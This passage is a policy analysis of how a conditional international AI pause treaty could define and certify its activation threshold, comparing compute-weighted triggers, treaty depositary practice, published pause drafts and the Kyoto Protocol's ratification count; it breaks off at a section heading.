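# Fixed compute weights and certifying bodies: deciding when a conditional AI pause takes effect

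## How a treaty takes effect, and what a conditional AI pause must specify

A conditional AI pause is an agreement between states to halt or limit the training of the most capable AI systems. It binds no state until enough have joined, and a clause called the activation condition sets how much participation is enough. Drafters of treaties on trade, pollution and weapons have written such clauses for decades, and their experience is the best available guide to writing one for AI.

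States would make a pause conditional because none wants to stop alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from late 2025, but the argument for a condition requires only that the gap be short. With a condition, a cautious government can ratify early and give up nothing until its rivals are bound too.

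Computing power is the proposed measure of participation because it is one of the few inputs to AI that outsiders can count. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and Scher and colleagues point out that a concentrated supply chain makes new ones traceable. Since chips differ in speed, they use a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip that does twice the arithmetic of an H100 in the same time counts as two. A treaty would have to specify which arithmetic, because the ratio between two chips depends on the number format they use. Their plan would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

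The share of computing power covered by a pause shows who has joined, but it is a much weaker guide to how dangerous the uncovered remainder is, because algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Suppose a pause takes effect with 80% of the world's chips covered, and the total stock then stays constant. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, after two years the uncovered 20% could train what would have taken 180% of the stock at the start.

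### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on how treaties take effect. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting. States then sign it. A signature can bind a state at once if the treaty so provides, but states usually sign large treaties subject to ratification. Such a signature commits them to little, though Article 18 requires them to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until they make clear that they do not intend to join.

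Ratification is how a state establishes, towards other states, its consent to be bound by a treaty. The government records that consent in a formal document, the instrument of ratification, and deposits it with the depositary, the state or official who receives ratifications, counts them and notifies everyone concerned. Under Article 16, this deposit normally establishes the state's consent internationally, regardless of any earlier parliamentary vote. The UN Secretary-General is depositary of more than 560 multilateral treaties, according to the Peace Palace Library's *United Nations Treaty Collection*.

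A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Article 24 leaves the manner and date to the treaty itself. If the treaty doesn't specify them, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. This default has had little practical effect. The United Nations drafting handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) records that it had never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. Most treaties also add a delay of between thirty days and twelve months after the condition for entry into force is met, so that governments can pass legislation and the depositary can notify states. A recent United Nations notice announced that a convention on the judicial sale of ships would enter into force on 17 February 2026.

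With a conditional pause, years could pass between a state's ratification and the treaty's entry into force, and there is little law on what the state may do in the meantime. The duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose continues after ratification, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". A state that had ratified would probably not breach that duty by starting its largest training run yet, since the treaty is designed so that nobody has to stop early, though a rival could argue otherwise. Negotiators can fill the interval by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally, as they often do with commodity agreements. Of the six cocoa agreements concluded from 1972 on, five had never definitively entered into force when the United Nations handbook appeared. Provisional application suits states that gain from starting early, but a government that ratified a pause because it would not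 have to stop alone has no reason to accept it.

Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's provisions on entry into force, on the depositary and on "other matters arising necessarily before the entry into force" apply from the day the negotiators adopt the text. An activation clause can therefore operate before the pause binds anyone. A procedure for measuring computing power presumably could too, if the text makes that measurement a precondition.

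### Counting states and adding up weights

Some activation conditions require a number of states. Others require a combined weight, where a state's weight is the share of some total that it contributes, such as its percentage of trade, emissions or computing power. Several require both. The United Nations handbook reprints examples of each:

| Treaty | Number of states | Combined weight | Basis of the weights |
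| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, 2003 | 40 | none | none |
| International Copper Study Group, 1989 | none | 80% of copper trade | annex to the text |
| International Jute Study Group, 2001 | none | 60% of jute trade | annex to the text |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 | two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances | estimates for 1986, not printed in the text |
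| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions | 1990 emissions, as reported by the time of adoption |

Requiring a high number of states ensures that a treaty has broad acceptance before it starts, and weighting them ensures that it includes the states it needs in order to work. The commodity agreements weigh exporters and importers separately. The 2001 cocoa agreement needed five exporting countries with 80% of exports and importing countries with 60% of imports, so that neither side of the market would be bound while the other stayed out. According to the handbook, requiring particular categories of states normally delays entry into force.

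For an AI pause, a threshold based only on the number of participating states would be close to useless. Forty states with hardly any large data centres between them could bring the pause into effect while every frontier developer continued its work. A threshold based on the participants' combined computing power avoids this, but two large states might meet it by themselves. Also requiring a minimum number of states would then serve mainly to make the pause look less like a private arrangement between those two.

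### Frozen and live baselines

Weights change over time, so the drafters must decide when to measure them. A frozen baseline fixes the weights at one date and uses them for every later count, as the Kyoto negotiators did with a published table of emissions. With a live baseline, someone recalculates the weights from current data for each count.

In this example, the world has three countries, and a pause takes effect when states with at least 75% of computing power have ratified it. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, and the numbers are invented.

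| | At signing | Weight | Three years later | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 5 million | 50% | 6 million | 30% |
| Country B | 3 million | 30% | 4 million | 20% |
| Country C | 2 million | 20% | 10 million | 50% |
| Total | 10 million | 100% | 20 million | 100% |

If A and B ratify in the third year, they count for 80% under the frozen baseline and the pause takes effect, even though they now own only half the world's chips and C is free to keep training with the other half. Under a live baseline, they would count for 50% and the pause would not take effect.

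Now suppose that A and C ratify straight after signing and B stays out. With frozen weights, their total stays at 70% and the pause does not take effect, even when their real share has grown to 80%. With live weights, the pause takes effect at some point during the three years, on a day when no government deposited an instrument. This is awkward because somebody has to be measuring compute at the time to know that the total has passed the threshold, which can happen when a data centre opens in one country or closes in another. Under frozen weights, the total can pass the threshold only when a new instrument arrives, so whoever receives the instruments will know.

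### When one state has a veto

A state has a veto over entry into force if the others cannot reach the threshold without it. Call the threshold T and the state's weight w, both in per cent. Without that state, the most that can ratify is 100 − w. This falls short of T exactly when

w > 100 − T.

With a threshold of 75%, any state with more than 25% of the compute has a veto. In the example, A and B each have a veto at signing and C does not. Three years later, on a live baseline, A still has its veto, C has gained one by building more compute, and B has lost its veto even though its own compute has not shrunk.

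A state with exactly 25% of the weight cannot block the pause if the clause requires "at least" 75%, but it can if the combined weight must "exceed" 75%. Two states with 15% each can also block it together. Under the "at least" wording, a state needs more than 25% to hold a veto alone, so at most three states can have one. At a threshold of 90%, up to nine can. Lowering the threshold removes some vetoes, but a state with 60% of the world's computing power keeps its veto at any threshold above 40%, and a pause that could start with only 40% covered would hardly reassure the states that had joined.

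### What a depositary may decide

In most treaties, the depositary announces that the condition for taking effect has been met. Article 76 of the Vienna Convention (reprinted with Article 77 in the United Nations handbook) makes the depositary's functions international in character and requires it to act impartially, even when it and a state disagree about how it is performing them. Its duties under Article 77 are clerical. It keeps the original text, receives signatures and instruments, examines whether each is "in due and proper form", passes on communications, and informs states when the required number of instruments has arrived. Article 77 mentions only the number of instruments, not their weights. The depositary may not settle a disagreement with a state over its performance and must bring it to the attention of the signatory and contracting states or, where appropriate, the competent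 organ of the international organisation concerned.

Negotiators may give a depositary further duties, since Article 77 applies "unless otherwise provided in the treaty". But the Secretary-General discourages duties that do not fit the role and does not accept every treaty offered for deposit.

In practice, the Secretary-General has relied on others to confirm the weights. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) gives the example of the convention that created the UN's shipping organisation. To enter into force, it needed 21 states, including seven with fleets of at least a million gross tons each. The Secretary-General sent the available tonnage data to the chairman of the organisation's preparatory committee and announced entry into force only after the chairman confirmed them. The Montreal Protocol was harder because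 it set 1986 as the year for the weights but listed no figures, so the Secretary-General waited for confirmation based on data from the parties. Both counts went smoothly, but nobody disputed the figures.

When states contested the count for the Genocide Convention, the Secretary-General referred the question to the General Assembly. The convention needed twenty ratifications or accessions to take effect, and in 1950 some of these came with reservations, statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. Other states had objected to the reservations, so it was unclear whether those ratifications and accessions counted towards the twenty. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion in November 1950 and received it in May 1951. Six months was quick for a court, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the entire American lead in AI is also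 six months.

The General Assembly then instructed the Secretary-General to accept instruments with reservations, pass no judgement on their legal effect and leave each state to draw its own conclusions. That can work for reservations, because two states can disagree about their obligations to each other while the treaty operates for everyone else. It would work badly for deciding whether a pause has met its threshold, because any government that decided the count fell short would keep training models.

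Even a simple count of instruments can go wrong. In 1973 Fiji deposited the last of the ten instruments needed to bring a 1930 protocol on statelessness into force, and the Secretary-General announced that it would enter into force. One of the earlier nine had come from China in 1935, and the government in Beijing replied that it did not recognise an instrument from "the defunct Government of China". According to the United Nations summary of practice, the Secretary-General then treated the condition as never having been met and circulated a notice saying so. Little depended on that protocol, but if it had been an AI pause, companies might already have shut down training runs because of the first notice.

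A certifying body, by contrast, determines and declares that a factual condition has been met. It needs a method of measurement, access to evidence, and the authority to reach a conclusion that some states dislike. States have sometimes kept this job for themselves. The 1983 statutes of an international centre for genetic engineering were to enter into force once at least 24 states had ratified them, had "ascertained among themselves" that there was enough money, and had notified the depositary, which only had to receive the notification.

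Establishing the facts is the hard part for computing power. Copper trade appears in published statistics, but there is no worldwide compute registry, meaning an official record of chips or data centres with their locations and owners. Scher and colleagues expect that locating existing chips would take supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, inspections and intelligence work, and that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. In their plan, the coalition does this work as part of the agreement. A conditional pause needs at least a usable estimate before anyone is bound to open a data centre to inspectors.

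Besides the level of the threshold, a conditional pause must therefore specify whether each country's share of computing power is fixed at signing or recalculated when the count is made, and who declares that the threshold has been met. It must also specify who settles the matter if a state disputes the count, and whether anyone must stop training in the meantime.

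## What published AI pause proposals say about taking effect

None of the treaty drafts discussed below ties its start to a share of the world's computing power. One would take effect once any two states had ratified it, and the two most detailed have no article on when they take effect. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has described a pause that would depend on its rivals' participation, but the terms are too vague for anyone to tell when that condition has been met.

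### Any two states

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten review among other proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would ban AI systems developed with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state deposited its ratification with the UN Secretary-General, and would bind each later member 30 days after that state's own deposit.

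Two states with no large data centres could therefore bring the treaty into force, and it would then bind only them. A state with frontier developers could join at any time, but it would have to pause within weeks whether or not its rivals joined. The United States and China could avoid this by agreeing to join formally on the same day. The condition that each pauses only if the other does would then be in a private understanding outside the treaty.

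The draft instead lets a member withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member makes that judgement itself, so it might cite a rival's continued training as the reason. But it would still have to pause alone for those six months, on top of any time that passed before it gave notice, which is roughly what a conditional pause is meant to prevent.

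The clause's advantage is that its date is hard to dispute. Anyone can count two instruments and add 60 days without measuring any chips. For other disagreements, the draft provides only negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice, so no one has final authority to settle them. Members would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, but they would still have to negotiate the creation of an agency to check the reports.

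### Drafts built around the great powers

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with fifteen articles, including rules for withdrawal, but none is about ratification or entry into force. They also sketch six stages by which governments might reach such an agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information and test ways of verifying how chips are used, and put the full agreement into operation in the fourth stage. No stage has a numerical trigger, and Scher and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

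Their draft does imply one condition, that both the United States and China join. The two countries are the initial members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The council appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and keeps the technical rules up to date. These institutions could not work as designed without both countries, and Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would be viable unless both joined. Negotiators could make the condition explicit by adding a clause that starts the pause when both have ratified. Such a clause would need no compute weights or baseline, and checking it would require only the two ratification documents.

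It would also give no assurance about anyone else. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly every other state and to deal with the rest through export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities. A government that shares this expectation has little need for a compute threshold, but one that doubts it would want more of the world's chips covered before it paused.

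They also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only from their share of the total, which counts against using percentages in general. In the three-country example above, a pause that starts at exactly 75% leaves 2.5 million H100-equivalents outside when the world has 10 million, and 5 million when it has 20 million. A clause could directly cap the number of chips left outside, but someone would then have to estimate how many chips the outsiders own.

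If negotiators adopted the draft as it stands, the default rule of the Vienna Convention would apply, and the agreement would take effect only once every state that negotiated it had consented to be bound. That would produce the intended result if only the United States and China negotiated, but with fifty states, any one of them could keep the agreement from taking effect.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same articles but spreads power more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency open to all members.

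| | Scher and colleagues | The book's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
| Most council decisions | consensus | majority |
| Who monitors chips | the member states, coordinated by the technical body | the new agency |
| Clause on entry into force | none | none |

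The book's draft treaty reserves five seats on the assumption that all five permanent members will join, but no clause delays the treaty from taking effect until they do. The drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and expect governments to negotiate the real text, so the missing clause is probably unfinished work rather than a deliberate choice to omit a threshold.

Yet the date of entry into force has large consequences in both drafts. Each bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of older models, which it classes as "post-training", to 10²³ FLOP. If a company completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the day before the agreement takes effect, it keeps the model and may go on training it with up to a thousandth of the original computation. If the agreement had taken effect a month earlier, the company could not legally have finished the run. Until the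 threshold for a pause is met, developers therefore have a reason to finish their largest runs quickly, and any dispute about the date would affect which runs were lawful.

The drafts' dispute procedures would be little help with that, because only parties can use them, and the agreement has no parties and no Executive Council until it is in force. Under these procedures, a member may raise a concern about how the agreement is being implemented. The state concerned must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the Executive Council takes up whatever remains unresolved. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the procedure, allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose five because AI moves faster.

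Negotiators could write a separate procedure that applies from the day they adopt the text. If a council like the one Scher and colleagues propose ran it, either the United States or China could block a finding that the threshold had been met. The fifteen-member council, by contrast, could outvote them both, which might make the two governments reluctant to let it decide when they must stop.

### The chip register comes too late

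Both drafts would create a compute registry. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must submit a register of its chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register must list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers (where available) and interconnections, and the party must update it at least every 90 days. The agreement by Scher and colleagues repeats the clause in the book's draft almost word for word.

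Such a register would be good evidence of how much computing power each member has, but it would come too late to show that a compute threshold for entry into force had been met. If the pause could start only when its members held 75% of the world's compute, someone would have to establish that share before it started. The members' registers would be due up to four months after the start, and the technical body that receives them would not exist until the pause had begun.

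Moving the deadline forward would solve only part of the problem, because the parties' registers would cover only the compute inside the agreement. Calculating the parties' share of all compute also requires the amount outside the agreement. To estimate that amount, a certifier would have to fall back on the tracing methods that Scher and colleagues describe, from sales records to satellite images.

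These methods work best on large sites. Scher and colleagues write that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A count made before entry into force might therefore include only sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a much higher cut-off than the register's 16. A state could then reduce its weight by building several sites of 9,000. Both drafts forbid parties to split up clusters to escape the rules, but that prohibition also begins only when the treaty takes effect.

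The drafts supply a unit for an early count, but it needs tightening. They define an H100-equivalent as about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or as a score of about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The two definitions agree for the H100, but they can differ for other chips. A hypothetical chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers counts as half an H100 under the first definition, but as a whole one under the second if the certifier uses its 8-bit speed. The difference seldom matters for deciding whether a cluster is large enough to inspect, but it could move a country's share by several percentage points if one country relied heavily on such chips.

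The staged plan suggests one way to get figures earlier. In its second stage, the United States and China would confidentially disclose details of their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and other countries could volunteer how many large data centres they have. Scher and colleagues also recommend that governments use their intelligence services to gather information about one another's chips before the agreement enters into force. Such information might satisfy the two powers, who would each rely on their own analysts anyway, but it would be a weak basis for a public finding that binds other countries, since they could not see the evidence.

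Another solution is for the treaty to take effect in two steps, with registration and inspection first and the halt in training later. The first step could have a low threshold based only on the number of ratifications, and the registers it produced would provide data for the second step's count. States would have to open their data centres while their rivals could still train, which is a disadvantage, but a smaller one than halting their own training. The Luxembourg Rail Protocol, a treaty on financing railway equipment, dealt with a similar problem by requiring a certificate that its registry was ready before the treaty could take effect.

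### Pauses that depend on a model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, in which a pause depends on the danger of a particular model. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. The treaty could be in force for years without pausing any work. Scholefield and colleagues write that it would need both the United States and China to be effective, but their recommendations include no rule on entry into force.

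In this scheme a technical body makes a finding and governments must act on it, which is also how a certified compute threshold would work. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, so other institutes would have to accept their results. A compute count might have the same weakness. China had no official institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The recommendations contain no procedure for what happens if American officials refuse to trust a Chinese finding about a Chinese model.

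Certifying that a system is safe is also harder than certifying how much compute exists, because there is a definite number of chips, even when estimates of it are poor. The British institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, applies the same idea to companies. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers are notified. They pause related work too, until they have analysed the danger and put precautions in place. A single failed test is enough to start a pause among all participants. A company could therefore promise in advance to stop when others do, but the promise would not specify how much of the industry had to take part before stopping was worthwhile.

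### Anthropic's conditions

In a blog post of 4 June 2026, "When AI Builds Itself", Anthropic argued that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the proposal as a mechanism that developers could use if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the consequences.

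Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai took this to mean that companies would stop simultaneously, subject to effective verification, and that both American and Chinese participation would be essential. This reading is reasonable, but Anthropic's wording names no country, and "multiple" could mean two.

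The phrase "near the frontier" is even less precise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. The condition might therefore be met without any Chinese companies if "near" meant within six months of the best model, while several might have to join if it meant within a year. The list of companies near the frontier could also change with every major release, so the condition works like a live baseline with no agreed method of measurement. Anthropic's sentence does not specify who would draw up the list or confirm that the companies on it had stopped.

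Others have taken up verification. A letter reported by Fortune (2026) in July called for international coordination to build tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Companies can promise one another to stop, but without government backing, no one could force a company to keep that promise once a competitor seemed to be cheating.

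In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development without halting training. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and could outrun people's ability to control it if left unchecked. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

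Amodei was more explicit in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That is also a condition, but Anthropic, rather than an outside body, would decide whether it had been met.

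These statements are compatible with the June post, since a company may want the world to have an option that it hopes never to use. But they show that the June condition is far from a commitment. Even if every well-resourced laboratory offered to stop, the condition would not oblige Anthropic to stop on a particular day.

The outside evaluators, whom Anthropic had begun working with by November, would be useful whichever policy was adopted. Evaluators with employee-like access could check whether a company had halted a training run, and could probably confirm how many chips it was using. They could not work out a country's share of the world's compute, because that also depends on chips held by companies and governments that give them no access.

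### Accurate conditions and checkable ones

Finke asks what conditions should be met before states relax or lift an agreement's limits on AI. He judges possible conditions by four criteria: how accurately they reflect the real level of risk, whether everyone can verify that they have been met, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke finds that more accurate criteria are generally harder to verify. He rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability but low for accuracy, because the passing of five years is little evidence of whether AI has become safe. He rates progress in safety research and in society's readiness high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability, because experts may disagree about how much progress is enough. Withdrawal for "extraordinary events" is an exception to the trade-off, since he rates it low on both.

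The same tension applies to starting a pause. A simple count of ratifications is the easiest condition to verify and the least accurate. A test of whether every company able to build a frontier model has joined would be much more accurate, but it would reopen the argument over who is near the frontier. A compute share lies between the two, and freezing the weights at signing would make it easier to verify but somewhat less accurate.

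Finke ranks accuracy first, sovereignty second and verifiability third. Verifiability probably deserves a higher rank for activation, because states that disagree about whether a pause has begun have no common limits already in force. If they disagree about relaxing a pause, the existing limits can continue to bind them all.

He also warns that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose, while others may try to keep an agreement going after it is no longer needed. Concealed chips could distort an activation count in either direction. Suppose ratifying states own 7 million H100-equivalents and the rest of the world owns 3 million, so true coverage is 70%. If outsiders hide 1 million of theirs, the certifier sees 7 million out of 9 million, or 78%, and a pause with a 75% threshold starts too early. If a ratifying state hides 1 million instead, the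 certifier sees 6 million out of 9 million, or 67%. A state could ratify to please its allies and then delay the pause by under-reporting its own chips.

Even an honest count goes out of date quickly. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, which is partly why Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. If a pause took effect six months after meeting its threshold, a large data centre whose construction began after the certifier's count could already be running outside the pause.

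Finke recommends leaving the exact conditions for relaxing the limits until later. An agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The limits would already be in force while this organisation worked. If negotiators instead adopted a treaty now and asked a new body to settle how to measure compute for activation, training would continue while that body worked, and any state that wanted more time could get it by refusing to agree on the method.

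## The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement: emission shares fixed in a published table

The two main climate treaties could each take effect only once the states that had ratified accounted for a set share of emissions. Negotiators fixed each state's share before any state ratified. They used figures that governments had already reported under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which avoided a dispute over how to measure emissions. Kyoto still took more than seven years to enter into force, while Paris took less than eleven months.

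### Kyoto's two conditions

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It limits the emissions of industrialised countries, known as Annex I parties because the Framework Convention lists them in its first annex. Under Article 25, the Protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the Convention had ratified it, including Annex I parties that together accounted for at least 55% of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

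China and India ratified in August 2002 and counted towards the 55 states, but their emissions were left out of the emissions count because they were not in Annex I. That suited a treaty that set no limits for them. In an AI pause, the choice of which countries to include could matter as much as the weights they are given. If the total covered only countries with large data centres at signing, a country that built its first ones later would never count towards it.

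Article 25 defines 1990 emissions as the amounts that Annex I parties had communicated, by the date of adoption, in their first national reports under the Convention. It does not give national percentages, which appear in a table of 34 countries at the back of the Kyoto conference report (UNFCCC, 1997). *The Kyoto Protocol*, a booklet in which the UNFCCC secretariat reprints the treaty, states that this table is not part of the Protocol. The Protocol's own annexes list the gases it covers and each country's target.

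The definition is therefore the binding rule, and the table is the secretariat's application of it. The secretariat could presumably have corrected a copying error in the table without a treaty amendment. But a government that later revised its estimate for 1990 could not have used the new figure, because Article 25 covers only figures communicated by December 1997.

Estimates of a past year's emissions do change. Sierra Club Canada's *Emissions trends by country*, which the environmental group drew from the secretariat's compilations in October 1997, lists 55.4 million tonnes for Sweden in a column that appears to be for 1990. The conference table from two months later lists 61.3 million, about a tenth more. The two figures for the United States differ by less than 0.2%. Without a rule on which report to use, countries could have argued over which estimate for 1990 should count.

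The secretariat excluded emissions and absorption from land use and forestry, because countries had reported them in different ways. Some former communist countries did not want 1990 as the reference year for their commitments. Hungary had declared under the Convention that it would use the average of 1985 to 1987, and Bulgaria had chosen 1988, as UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) records. The Protocol let such countries keep their own base years for their targets, but Article 25 used 1990 for everyone, which kept the count separate from the bargaining over targets.

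Governments had written these reports to describe their climate policies, not to set their weight in a count, which probably limited the scope for manipulation. The first table of computing power would lack that advantage, because every government supplying figures would know how the figures would be used.

### How Russia became indispensable

With a threshold of 55%, a veto required more than 45% of the weight, and no single country had that much. The United States had 36.1% and Russia had 17.4%. Together they had 53.5%, so if both stayed out, the other countries could reach only 46.5%.

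Every state that refuses to join makes the remaining ones harder to do without. If the threshold is T and the states staying out have a combined weight of a, then any other state has a veto when its weight w satisfies

w > 100 − T − a.

In Kyoto's case, the refusals had this effect:

| States staying out | Weight needed for a veto | States with a veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | more than 45% | none |
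| United States | more than 8.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | more than 6.8% | Russia, Japan, Germany |

The United States signed the Protocol in 1998, but the Clinton administration never sent it to the Senate, and the Bush administration rejected it in March 2001, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Kyoto Protocol*. Without the United States, the Protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Australia had only 2.1% of the emissions, but once it also refused to ratify, Japan, with 8.5%, and Germany, with 7.4%, could each block the Protocol too. Japan's share had been slightly too small to do so when only the United States was out.

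The treaty took effect without the United States, the largest emitter, because the threshold was only 55%. A threshold of 64% or higher would have given the United States a veto. Each country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little whatever the others do, so a partial climate treaty still has some value. An AI pause that left out more than a third of the world's computing power would be much less useful to its participants, since a single developer outside it could keep building the systems the pause was meant to prevent.

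### The count from 2001 to 2004

UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2003) lists the date of each ratification and the weight it added. Adding them in order gives the following running total, with Russia's later deposit in the last row:

| Date | States depositing instruments | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March and November 2001 | Romania, Czech Republic | 2.4% |
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland, the 55th party | 2.4% |
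| 30 and 31 May 2002 | Norway, Slovakia, all 15 EU members | 27.3% |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 35.8% |
| July to October 2002 | Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Estonia | 37.4% |
| December 2002 | Poland, Canada, New Zealand | 43.9% |
| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.2% |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.6% |

The Kyoto Protocol reached the required 55 ratifications when the ratifying countries accounted for only 2.4% of the industrialised world's emissions. If the number of ratifications had been the only condition, the treaty would have taken effect with almost none of the countries that had to cut emissions.

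By June 2002 Japan and Germany had ratified, leaving Russia as the only one of the three states with a veto that had not. After Switzerland ratified, the ratifying states' total share of emissions did not change for sixteen months. Anyone with the table could see that Russia's ratification would be enough. In April 2004 the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Kyoto Protocol* (2004), written for people who work with cooling equipment, stated that Russia's 17.4% would meet the condition. The Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, ninety days after Russia deposited its ratification.

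The official total of 44.2% is the sum of percentages that the secretariat had already rounded to one decimal place. The tonnages in the same table give 44.4%. The difference did not matter because the threshold was more than ten points away, but two-tenths of a point could decide a closer count. A treaty that relies on a table should therefore state whether the percentages or the underlying quantities prevail.

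### What old figures cost

Four countries with Kyoto targets, Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine, are missing from the table because it covers only countries that had submitted their first reports by the deadline. When Slovenia and Lithuania ratified in 2002 and 2003, they counted toward the required number of states but not toward the required share of emissions. Leaving out the four countries could not have changed the outcome, because the treaty could have taken effect without Russia only if their combined 1990 emissions had been about 3.2 billion tonnes, more than the 2.4 billion Russia itself emitted.

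A state missing from the table adds nothing to the count if it ratifies, and if it stays out, its omission makes the total smaller and the threshold easier for the others to reach. A government that opposed an AI pause would therefore gain nothing by withholding its chip figures from such a table, but the pause could start with a smaller share of the world's computing power covered than the stated percentage.

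The more familiar complaint about Kyoto's frozen figures is that Russia kept the weight of its Soviet-era industry, even though industrial production in the former Soviet republics collapsed after 1990 and emissions fell considerably. But the treaty would still have needed Russia under current figures, because the United States had refused to ratify. If Russia's emissions had fallen by a third and everyone else's had stayed at the 1990 level, the countries that had ratified by 2003 would have had 47.1% instead of 44.4%, still far short of the required 55%. Russia's emissions would have had to fall by nearly 90% for the others to reach that threshold without it, even if Australia had also ratified.

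Using current figures could even have kept Kyoto from taking effect. The Encyclopedia.com article includes forecasts that American greenhouse gas emissions would be up to 25% above the 1990 level by 2012. If American carbon dioxide emissions had risen by that much and Russia's had fallen by a third, with no change elsewhere, the ratifying countries' share would have been only 54.2% after Russia joined, just short of the threshold.

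That is a good argument for freezing the shares in a climate treaty, but a weaker one for an AI pause. If a live count fell short of the threshold, it would at least be an accurate warning that too much computing capacity lay outside the agreement. The warning would also matter more, because computing power grows far faster than emissions ever have.

Critics disputed emissions data in the Kyoto years. In 2006 researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated that the United Kingdom might be emitting 92% more methane than it declared, and France 47% more. But the Article 25 count covered only carbon dioxide, and it had ended in 2004. Governments also have more reason to contest a figure when the count is close, and a challenge to this table was unlikely to change the result. Russia's ratification would have carried the total past 55% even if its true emissions in 1990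 had been a seventh of the published figure.

### What Russia stood to gain

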